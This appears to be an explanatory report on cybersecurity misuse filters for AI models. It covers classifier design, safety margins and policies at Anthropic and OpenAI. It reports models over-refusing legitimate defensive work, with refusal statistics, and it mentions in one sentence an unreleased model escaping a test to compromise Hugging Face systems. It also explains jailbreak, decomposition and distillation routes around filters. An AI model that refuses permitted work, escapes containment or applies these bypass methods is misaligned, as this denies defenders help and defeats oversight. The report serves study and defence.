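# Filtering Cyber Requests to Prevent Misuse of AI Models

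## What a cyber filter is and what is claimed about it

A cyber filter is an automated check that decides whether to block an AI model's help with a cybersecurity task. It can check the user's request, the model's response, or the model's internal state while it writes. Developers use these filters because a general-purpose model that is good at programming can also be good at breaking into software. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), all of the industry group's members have published safety frameworks that list advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

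In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, and Claude Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went to the general public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government placed export controls on both models three days after the launch, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all users, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

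The dispute over these filters concerns misuse, in which a person asks a model for help with an attack. A model can also do damage that nobody requested, for instance by breaking into a system while working on another task. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some safety frameworks treat deliberate misuse and unintentional hazards separately, and OpenAI distinguishes misuse from misalignment in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Unrequested harm calls for other remedies and is outside the scope of this report.

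### One request through a deployed model

A programmer might paste a few hundred lines of code into a chatbot and ask it to find the flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, describes the points where such a request can fail.

The first is the model itself. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by changing its parameters, without adding a separate program. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 allows debugging and human-led searches for vulnerabilities. It prohibits malicious work, such as developing advanced malware. It also prohibits some research that has legitimate uses: long autonomous searches for vulnerabilities, and attacks that chain several flaws together against someone else's live system. The policy permits the programmer's request, so a well-trained model answers it.

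Classifiers are smaller AI systems around the model that label requests or responses as allowed or not allowed. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier checks only whether each message concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If the topic is cybersecurity, the conversation goes to a slower, more careful model, the "safety reasoner", which compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. For higher-risk uses of Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it produces text. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate system checks whether it is harmful.

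A request about one flaw in one file should get through these safeguards. If the programmer instead has the model search software at scale for flaws and build working attacks from them, the classifiers should block the work unless OpenAI has checked the user's identity and purpose through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. The scheme is a form of verified access, in which a developer gives sensitive capabilities only to users it has vetted. OpenAI has since introduced a dedicated model for security professionals, *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

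In the last stage, after the model has answered, accounts that reach a set level of risk go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, tighten its filter, cut off its access to the strongest cyber capabilities or ban it. Because the user already has the answer by then, this review can only stop later ones.

Anthropic built Fable 5's protection from much the same parts but set the classifiers more cautiously at launch. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches harmless tasks rather than dangerous ones. People like the programmer may therefore have a legitimate request blocked, which is a false positive. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user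 and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The layers add more protection when they miss different requests. Suppose that refusal training, the classifiers and later review each miss one harmful request in ten. One in a thousand gets past all three if their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does if they all miss the same requests. For its biology safeguards, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two do not make the same errors. One in a thousand is still optimistic for any system under attack, because attackers look for requests that every layer misses.

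### The terms of the dispute

A request to find a flaw is *dual use*, meaning useful to attackers and defenders alike. The owner of the code can use an answer such as "this function never checks the length of its input" to fix the flaw, and an intruder can use the same answer to exploit it. The two cases differ in who is asking and whether they have permission, and a filter that sees only text has little evidence of either. In a second post on the Fable 5 safeguards, Anthropic calls all security capabilities dual use to some extent and sorts them by how much they favour the attacker.

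A *jailbreak*, which many authors also call a bypass, is a way of prompting that gets a model or its filter to allow what it should block. Suppose a homework assistant may explain methods but may not solve problems that a teacher has set, and a pupil gets it to solve an arithmetic problem by asking for a story in which a character reads the solution aloud. This jailbreak is narrow if it works only for that problem, but it is a *universal jailbreak* if the same story also gets him solutions in algebra, French and chemistry without any redesign.

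Suppose a filter blocks requests to solve a homework problem. A student can still ask what 7 times 8 is, later ask what 56 plus 14 is, and write down the solution herself. This is *decomposition*, which means splitting a prohibited task into individually permitted requests and combining the answers elsewhere. A jailbreak works because the filter mislabels a request, so a better classifier might catch it. Decomposition works even when the filter labels every request correctly, so a defender has to look at several requests together. GPT-5.6 does some of this with automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations.

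*Uplift* is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the tools the attacker already has. A model that explains how to reset the password on a home router gives no uplift over the printed manual. The baseline changes over time, which Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before any other tool did would have given an attacker a lot of uplift, but one that finds it today gives none, because every scanner detects it. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the same changing baseline, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A bypass that yields no more than existing tools do scores zero for capability gain.

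### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

Critics of cyber filters tend to combine three separate claims: that no filter catches every harmful cyber request, that filters therefore only make misuse harder, and that this protection weakens as capability grows. Someone could accept that every filter misses some harmful requests and still think a particular filter stops most attackers for years.

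The best supported of these claims is that no filter catches everything, and the developers largely accept it. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. It compared this to ordinary software, which is never free of vulnerabilities either, but added that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. OpenAI went further in July, saying that some universal jailbreaks, the most serious kind of failure, likely exist for any model.

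A single harmful answer shows that one filter is imperfect. The claim that filters in general are imperfect rests on a longer record of testers breaking new filters after developers repaired the old ones, and on an argument from dual use. A filter could catch every harmful cyber request by refusing all cyber requests. But a filter that lets defenders work must allow some text that an attacker could equally have written, and it will sometimes misclassify attackers as defenders or defenders as attackers. Evidence against the claim would have to be a filter that stayed useful to defenders while skilled attackers with ample time and money failed to break it. A short period without a successful attack is weak evidence. At the end of June, Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the public had had access to the model for about three days.

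The claim about cost is harder to assess, because the word "only" could cover almost any amount. A leaky filter might add ten minutes to an attacker's work, or so many months that the attacker gives up. Assessing the claim requires measuring how much time, money and skill a bypass takes, and how well the model still performs afterwards. These measurements vary widely. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It bypassed the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

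Critics expect cyber filters to take little effort to bypass. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the speed of the bypass as all that mattered. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs a company that sells AI security, made the point more generally in The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*: "Determined individuals can bypass them, sometimes without significant effort." Anthropic replies that the bypasses reported so far reached only the safety margin or a little beyond, and that weaker models could do the same work. If that is right, the bypass achieved within days provided almost no uplift. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing what each jailbreak unlocked, as well as how many there were.

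The developers argue for layered filters on the grounds that serious misuse takes many steps. Anthropic holds that its classifiers make a successful jailbreak take a great deal of effort to produce, and that other layers limit the damage when one succeeds. OpenAI argues more specifically that a worthwhile cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially.

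OpenAI's argument holds only if failures have consequences. Take an attacker whose jailbreaks work 90% of the time on each exchange of a 100-exchange task. If any failure ends the attempt, because the attacker loses the account and the work, a complete run succeeds about once in 38,000 tries. If the attacker can simply retry a blocked step, the whole task takes about 111 requests, which is hardly a barrier. Account review is therefore more important than it first appears. The argument also fails if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that works at every step keeps the chance of success from falling as the task gets longer. This is why OpenAI says it concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that fit a single task.

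OpenAI aims for safeguards that take an attacker considerable time and effort to defeat, but its own report says that testers from the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers had information that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and live feedback from the classifiers, so their times don't show how long an outsider would need. Their results are still a reason to want a number behind the claim that defeating a filter is "very costly".

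The claim that filters protect less as models grow more capable covers two different processes. In one, the model behind the filter becomes more dangerous, so an attacker who gets past the filter can do more harm, even if getting past it is as hard as before. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute disabled the cyber safeguards on three OpenAI models and set them to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 of its uninterrupted runs and GPT-6.2 Astra all 12. A setup error started the models further inside the network than the testers intended, so the absolute results overstate the models' ability, but the gap between the models is still large given that they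 are only months apart.

In the other process, the attacker no longer needs the filtered model. One option is to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* names GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as a powerful example without guardrails. Another option is to copy the filtered model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how an outsider can train a second model on a filtered model's outputs, giving it some of the same cyber skill without the safeguards. Even harmless coding answers may teach the second model skills that are useful to an attacker. A filter that labels every request correctly is therefore of limited help against this route.

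Filters that improve at least as fast as the models behind them would be evidence against erosion, and there is some evidence of this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks. In the next release, however, OpenAI had to adjust the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks slip, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A proper test would follow successive models and record the price of the cheapest working bypass for each, along with the uplift that bypass gives over the best unfiltered model of the day. A rising price alone would not refute the critics if the uplift behind the filter rose faster.

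## Deciding which cyber requests to block

Before building a filter, a developer has to decide what it should block. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which the developer writes a detailed policy and then uses examples based on it to train models to refuse or flag requests. If the policy draws the line in the wrong place, a classifier that learns it perfectly will still block the wrong requests. The line is hard to draw in cybersecurity because the text of a request often does not show whether the user has permission to do what they are asking about.

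### What the text leaves out

A security team that finds a possible flaw checks whether anyone could exploit it by writing a proof of concept, a short program that triggers the flaw and shows what an attacker would gain. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, defends this step in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report on AI models refusing cybersecurity requests. A flaw that looks dangerous may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration, and researchers can hardly tell without trying to reproduce it. Running the program again after a repair shows whether the repair worked. Scientific American reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare used Anthropic's Mythos model in this way on its own critical code.

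An intruder would ask for the same proof of concept as a defender. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June also involved proofs of concept. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, go further and do most of what an intruder does, but under a contract. Their requests don't include the contract, and a model couldn't verify it if they did.

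Biology also has dual-use requests, but a developer can judge more of them by subject matter alone. OpenAI restricts help with tasks such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or scaling up a restricted process, and it bases its training examples on a broad range of dangerous agents. Few people outside specialised laboratories need such help, and those who do usually have an institution that can vouch for them, so OpenAI's access scheme for biology admits organisations, while its cybersecurity scheme also admits individuals. Software has no equivalent of a list of dangerous pathogens, because any program can contain a serious flaw, and looking for flaws is ordinary work for anyone who maintains software.

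Biology filters have also blocked harmless requests, so the contrast with cyber is one of degree. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company narrowed its biology classifier after launch so that many fewer harmless requests would trigger it. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris, who founded the vulnerability-management company, describes a question about bee flatulence that triggered a bioweapons filter.

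### Going by what users say they want

The simplest policy is to take users at their word. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, tested how far three unnamed frontier models already do this. They wrote two versions of a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that seemed to contain passwords, copy them elsewhere and erase the recent access logs. The versions differed only in their opening words, which in one version stated a malicious purpose. All three models refused that version and complied with the other.

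It is more worrying that the models complied at all. Cybersecurity experts who rated the request on its technical substance judged that an answer would carry out core steps of stealing credentials and have limited defensive value. A filter that blocks such requests only when users state malicious intent will miss attackers who don't state it. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, Irregular's summary of the work, calls stated intent unreliable for the same reason. One pair of requests cannot show how common this failure is, but the paper also reports that, oddly, models that complied with the password request refused to help collect posts from a website that tries to keep automated programs out.

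Models can be more likely to refuse honest users who say their intent is good. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt was legitimate. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students said they had permission, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others.

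Campbell and colleagues checked whether the gap came from a fault in the models or arose because students mentioned their permission mainly when asking for riskier things. They rewrote the refused prompts without the claim of permission, and the refusal rate on that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to account for most of the difference. They suggest that a justification marks a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate it with jailbreaks, whose writers often pretend to be security researchers. The sample is small, since the published rates imply that only about 6% of the prompts contained such a claim.

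A developer could train a filter not to treat a user's unverified claim as suspicious, but if the filter counted the claim in the user's favor, any attacker could make the same claim to get past it. It is safer for the filter to ignore the claim and judge what the user is asking the model to do.

### Going by technical content

Linder and colleagues propose rating each request on five parameters and ignoring its stated purpose. Their experts chose the parameters by looking for pairs of requests that scored the same but seemed to deserve different answers, and adding a parameter whenever they found such a pair. The last column of the table below gives the ratings for the password request.

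| Parameter | Question | Scale | Password request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack would the answer carry out? | None, minimal, meaningful, near-full | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could that attack do? | Five levels, negligible to catastrophic | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise does the answer contain? | Non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert | Apprentice |
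| Defensive benefit | How much could the answer improve the user's security? | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often do honest users ask for this? | Five levels, extremely rare to extremely common | Low |

Requests about the same private code can contribute very different amounts to an attack. Asking a model to check the code for syntax errors contributes nothing. Asking it to search for common security flaws contributes minimally, because an attacker would still have to work out how to use them. Asking it to write working exploits as well makes a meaningful contribution. If the user also asks the model to find vulnerable systems on the internet and run the exploits against them, the model would carry out nearly the whole attack.

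The more technically complex an answer is, the more it helps someone who lacks the expertise, whether they are an attacker or a defender. Defensive value accumulates across many users, so the frequency of a request matters. Offensive risk depends instead on how much a single answer could contribute to an attack, because a small share of attacks causes most of the damage.

The ratings can separate requests that older schemes group together. For example, MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, puts a request to make software start automatically on Windows in the same class as a request to do so on a piece of network equipment. Many people have reason to do this on Windows, the task is easy, and antivirus software would probably notice abuse. The network equipment request is rarer, and the task is harder to carry out and to detect. A policy could reasonably allow the Windows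 request and refuse the other.

Developers who use the framework choose their own policy. One of the paper's sample policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would block a request to review a company's domain-name settings because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though the review contributes almost nothing to an attack and has a significant benefit. Two looser policies would allow the request. Linder and colleagues say the strict policy would block many useful defensive requests.

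All of these policies require ratings, which experts have so far assigned by hand. The experts sometimes disagreed about the skill level a task requires, and they said it was highly subjective to estimate how often honest users make a request. The framework also evaluates each request separately, so it can miss an attack made up of requests that each score low.

Content is still a firmer basis than intent for deciding what to block, since an attacker can easily leave out a malicious preamble but must still ask for the action he needs. Content is not enough when a request would be very useful to both attackers and defenders. For example, a working exploit for a flaw in widely used software contributes a great deal to an attack, but a defender may also need it urgently. Rating the request more carefully won't show which of them sent it.

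### Going by who is asking, and about whose system

Knowing who is asking and whose system they mean to test would separate attackers from defenders. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) start with the target system. They propose that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own rather than only answering questions, should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems. Agents should always accept practice targets, such as the deliberately flawed servers that students use. For other targets, the decision depends on context, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that most security work falls into this group.

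They then tested whether eight models could tell real targets from practice ones. In one condition, the targets were bare dummy servers under the web addresses of real organisations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time, although there was nothing to harm. In another, Jones and colleagues inserted flawed pages into real websites from the four sensitive sectors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of these tasks, and six of the eight models refused at most 5%. GPT-5.2 did best, refusing 62%. The researchers wanted models to examine the target, recognise it as a live system and refuse for that reason, but this happened in only 18 of 800 runs.

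Models could get better at this by inspecting a target before they decide, as Jones and colleagues recommend. An agent might then recognise a hospital's website, but it still could not tell whether the hospital had hired the user. In one of their examples, a user claims to be a security engineer at Wikipedia and asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to test a login page. The agent declines because it cannot verify the claim. Jones and colleagues consider refusing right if the user is an attacker, but point out that an agent that refused all work on live systems would be useless to professionals.

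The remaining option is verified access, which checks a user's identity and purpose outside the conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such schemes. Security professionals told InternetUA that the models remain inconsistent even for verified users, who may get a full answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal the next.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories, mainly by how much they would help attackers compared with defenders. Ransomware is an example of *prohibited use*, which the classifiers should always block. Penetration testing is *high-risk dual use*. Security professionals do it as part of their daily work, but Anthropic expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Scanning publicly accessible systems is *low-risk dual use*, where Anthropic expects to allow many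 requests but still blocks a large fraction. Fixing a flaw that has already been identified is *benign*, and the classifiers should allow it.

Anthropic says that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as ways of evading security software, but that it blocks them anyway because they are so harmful and so common in real attacks. It also says that whether work in the high-risk category is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. Because it lacks this information, it treats everyone as unauthorised in that category.

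Anthropic treats a search for vulnerabilities as low risk if other models or tools could find the same flaw, and as high risk if other widely available models could not easily find it. It reasons that defenders generally gain more than attackers when someone finds and responsibly reports a flaw. If several public models can find the flaw anyway, blocking Fable 5 does little to hinder attackers and stops defenders from repairing it. Anthropic does block the automatic writing of exploits, and it tries to block searches for very complex flaws that normally only top experts can find.

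Blocking only the requests that would uncover flaws no other model could find is a sensible aim, but it is awkward to enforce. Nobody knows in advance which flaws a piece of code contains, so a request that will turn up a trivial mistake can look exactly like one that will turn up a flaw only this model could find. A classifier that reads the response has more information, but it would still have to judge what rival models could have found in the same code, and that changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

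Experts also disagree about how much belongs in the high-risk category. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Dozens of security experts who signed an open letter in June called models of this class "quite good" at this but "not uniquely good", CyberScoop reports. If they are right, little in the category needs blocking. The flaws in the Amazon report that prompted the suspension don't settle the question, because less capable models also found them, so they fall outside the category on either view.

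OpenAI pays more attention to how the user works. It lets GPT-5.6 help with a search that a human leads, as in the earlier example of the programmer, but reserves large automated searches and the development of chained exploits for users in its trusted access scheme.

OpenAI bases this line on what it thinks the models can do. It describes the recent gains as broad but shallow, because GPT-5.6 can work through many poorly defended systems but did not carry out complete attacks on well-defended ones in testing. The main new danger is therefore a moderately skilled person or small group attacking large numbers of weak targets. OpenAI also judges that its models are better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them, so broad access currently helps defenders more than attackers. It thinks this advantage may narrow as the models get better at attacking, and the policy would then have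 to change.

OpenAI's rule is probably the simpler one to enforce, because it is easier to tell from a conversation whether a person directs each step and how many systems a task covers than whether a flaw is beyond every other model. But OpenAI's rule allows a patient attacker to direct the search himself, while Anthropic's is at least meant to stop him if he is after something only the strongest model could find. Both companies exclude a defender without verified access who wants to scan a large codebase automatically for hard flaws before an attacker does.

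### The safety margin

A written policy sets out what the developer wants to block. The filter may block more than that, because classifiers make mistakes and the developer may prefer blocking harmless requests to letting harmful ones through. The extra requests blocked this way, which are probably harmless, make up Anthropic's safety margin.

Suppose that a classifier receives 10,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. At its ordinary setting, it blocks 15 of the harmful requests and 50 legitimate ones. At a more cautious setting, it blocks 19 harmful requests and 600 legitimate ones. The cautious setting therefore stops four more harmful requests but blocks 550 more legitimate ones, or nearly 140 for each additional harmful request stopped. Harmful requests are also a small minority of real traffic, since honest users far outnumber attackers. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how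 much damage a missed request could do, which is an argument for a more cautious setting on a more capable model.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. It says it accepted that this would frustrate users so that it could make the model's other capabilities widely available. After the Amazon report, it added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This enlarged the margin further, although by Anthropic's account the technique had only given access to routine defensive work and had done no harm.

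Luta Security's Moussouris objects to this. Routine coding and debugging, she writes, "is the daily work of defense", and most organisations that need the help will never qualify for access to Mythos. She would keep some safeguards and remove those most likely to block defenders. She also recalls that Anthropic's researchers once called a prototype classifier impractical because it refused too many harmless queries. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifiers to reduce false positives. It has narrowed its biology filter, which is some reason to believe it, but that filter did not have to separate two groups of people who do the same work.

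### How often models refuse defenders

The best independent count comes from the student competition. Campbell and colleagues, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, found that models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. The rate varied a great deal by task:

| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
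| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

In tests by Campbell and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training, so the figures are weak evidence about the classifiers around Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. They also counted vague or generic advice as a refusal, so the rates would be lower if they had counted only flat refusals.

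The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. However, Campbell and colleagues found that such words and claims of permission predicted individual refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning predicted them well. The models seem to have refused whatever resembled a harmful request rather than matching keywords, and a defender's question about how a piece of malware survives a restart closely resembles an attacker's.

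Figures for current models come mostly from the developers and are hard to interpret. OpenAI says that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that this can inconvenience harmless users. It does not say how much of the additional activity blocked was legitimate. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* reports a fallback rate of under 5% for Fable 5 at launch, before Anthropic added the stricter classifier. Even if that is accurate, an average over all users could hide a very high rate among defenders. If security work made up 2% of the traffic, the filter could block all of it and the overall fallback rate might still be under 5%.

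Without such counts, the case against the current filters depends on professionals' reports. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026), cybersecurity veteran Matt Suiche complained that asking for secure code was enough to send him to the weaker fallback model. He said the filter seemed to react to keywords. Anthropic's list classifies secure coding as benign, so flagging such a request is a false positive by the company's own standard.

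David Bianco, who writes for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, describes a more serious case in *The safety penalty* (2026). In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Bianco, Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic investigation, and the company lost time switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Few organisations could have made that switch at short notice. Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that refusals are pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models.

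Bianco argues that attackers face no such penalty, because they can choose a model that does not refuse. But defenders can switch models too, so how much either group loses depends on how much better the filtered models are. If open-weight models are nearly as good, as he believes, the filter denies attackers little, but defenders also lose little by switching, apart from the time and skill it takes. If the filtered models are much better, being blocked hurts both groups more. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to have a fallback ready before an incident.

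## Building the filter and measuring what it catches

The policy and the software that applies it both affect how many attackers a filter stops and how many defenders it blocks. The software has to check every conversation while the user waits, and checking them all carefully would cost too much. Developers therefore run a cheap check on all traffic and a careful one on a small part of it.

### The stages of GPT-5.6's filter

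In GPT-5.6's filter, a fast topic classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it mistakes a question about a school's printers for security work, the only consequence is that the slower safety reasoner has to read the conversation. The opposite mistake is worse, because a harmful conversation that looks like ordinary programming may never reach the reasoner. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI therefore runs two kinds of topic classifier side by side, an updated version of the one it used for earlier models and one that reads the model's activations. If either flags a conversation, the reasoner checks it. Luna, the cheapest of the three models, has only the updated version of the earlier classifier.

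The safety reasoner is a language model that OpenAI trained to compare responses with its list of threats. It probably uses the most compute per message of any stage, because it reasons in text before it decides. It can still misjudge dual-use work, since it reads only the conversation.

Some evidence suggests that a large general model is good at this task. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that supervision systems on the market performed poorly on a benchmark, and that a leading language model did significantly better when simply asked to monitor the inputs. However, such models often answered questions they had themselves flagged as harmful. This is a reason to have one model write a response and another judge it, as OpenAI does.

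A block is useful only if it comes before the user has read the answer, and chatbots usually show text as they write it. The activation classifiers on Sol and Terra therefore pause the text while a separate check runs. If the check finds nothing harmful, the text resumes, so a false alarm briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it. These classifiers can also send the safety reasoner a conversation that the topic classifier missed. Their main drawback is that OpenAI has to train and tune them separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models.

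When stages run in sequence, each one can let harmful requests through. In a hypothetical filter, a lightweight topic classifier sends 95 of every 100 harmful conversations to a reasoner, which blocks 85% of them. Together they catch about 81, and even a perfect reasoner could not catch more than 95. Because the reasoner can't catch what the classifier misses, developers set the classifier to flag far more conversations than they intend to block.

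### Passing a blocked request to a weaker model

When GPT-5.6's filter blocks a response, users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can retry the prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic automatically switches blocked requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Anthropic argues in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable 5. The fallback makes false positives less disruptive for users, so Anthropic can more easily justify a cautious classifier.

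An attacker whose request triggers the classifier may still get all the help the weaker model can give, but no more. Opus 4.8 was among the weaker models that could find the flaws described in the Amazon report, so someone who is blocked when trying that technique now may still get the same flaws from the fallback, unless its own safeguards intervene. This fits Anthropic's aim of withholding only what the stronger model adds.

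The weaker model can differ by subject. According to Anthropic's help pages, blocked requests about biology and chemistry now go to the newer Opus 5, while those about offensive cyber techniques still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic may not want to give Opus 5's hacking skills to people its classifier has flagged.

Users can trigger the filter without asking for anything suspicious. Fable 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, content from connected services and its memory of earlier conversations. A programmer could therefore lose access to the stronger model partway through a job by opening a project that contains security tests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports a similar warning from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate activity and slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated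 to cybersecurity. These interruptions are more disruptive when an agent has been working for hours than when someone is asking a single question.

### How Anthropic's classifiers became cheap enough to use widely

Anthropic's researchers have described in detail how they train classifiers, but they developed the published designs mainly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and block. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, while purifying restricted chemicals is prohibited.

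A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for every item on the list. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating and rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks, then trained two classifiers on the result. One classifier read the user's input, and the other read the model's output as it appeared, estimating at each step whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

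The first version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. It is probably the prototype that Moussouris recalled in her criticism of Fable 5. Sharma and colleagues then wrote a much longer list of harmless topics, built the classifiers from a smaller model, and reset the thresholds at which they block. In an automated test on chemical weapons questions, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without classifiers and fewer than 5% succeeded with the new version. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

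These results look better together than they should because they come from different versions. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype with the 44% refusal rate and didn't find a universal jailbreak, but the practical version faced only automated attempts. The increase in refusals was also more noticeable for questions about chemistry, just as a cyber filter's errors fall mostly on people who do security work.

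The human testing also exposed a programming error outside the classifiers, which let the system send up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the output classifier had flagged the text. One apparent universal jailbreak worked only because of this error. A developer therefore has to test the whole system, including the part that stops flagged text.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce the computing the older design needed and fix a weakness in it. The older design used one classifier to read the question and another to read the answer, so it could miss exchanges that are clearly harmful only when the question and answer are read together. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer in the context of the question. It was more robust but needed 50% more computing.

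They reduced the added computation in two steps. First, they put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, and it passed along about 10% of traffic. But the smaller classifier still had to read everything, so it accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation. Second, they replaced the smaller classifier with a *linear probe*, which takes the activations the model has already produced, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. By their estimate, a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

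A single odd activation could set off the probe, so the researchers trained it on averages over 16 consecutive tokens. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. A weighted combination of their scores then determines whether the system blocks the exchange. The table compares the versions and counts an attack as a serious bypass if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

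| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious bypasses per 100,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
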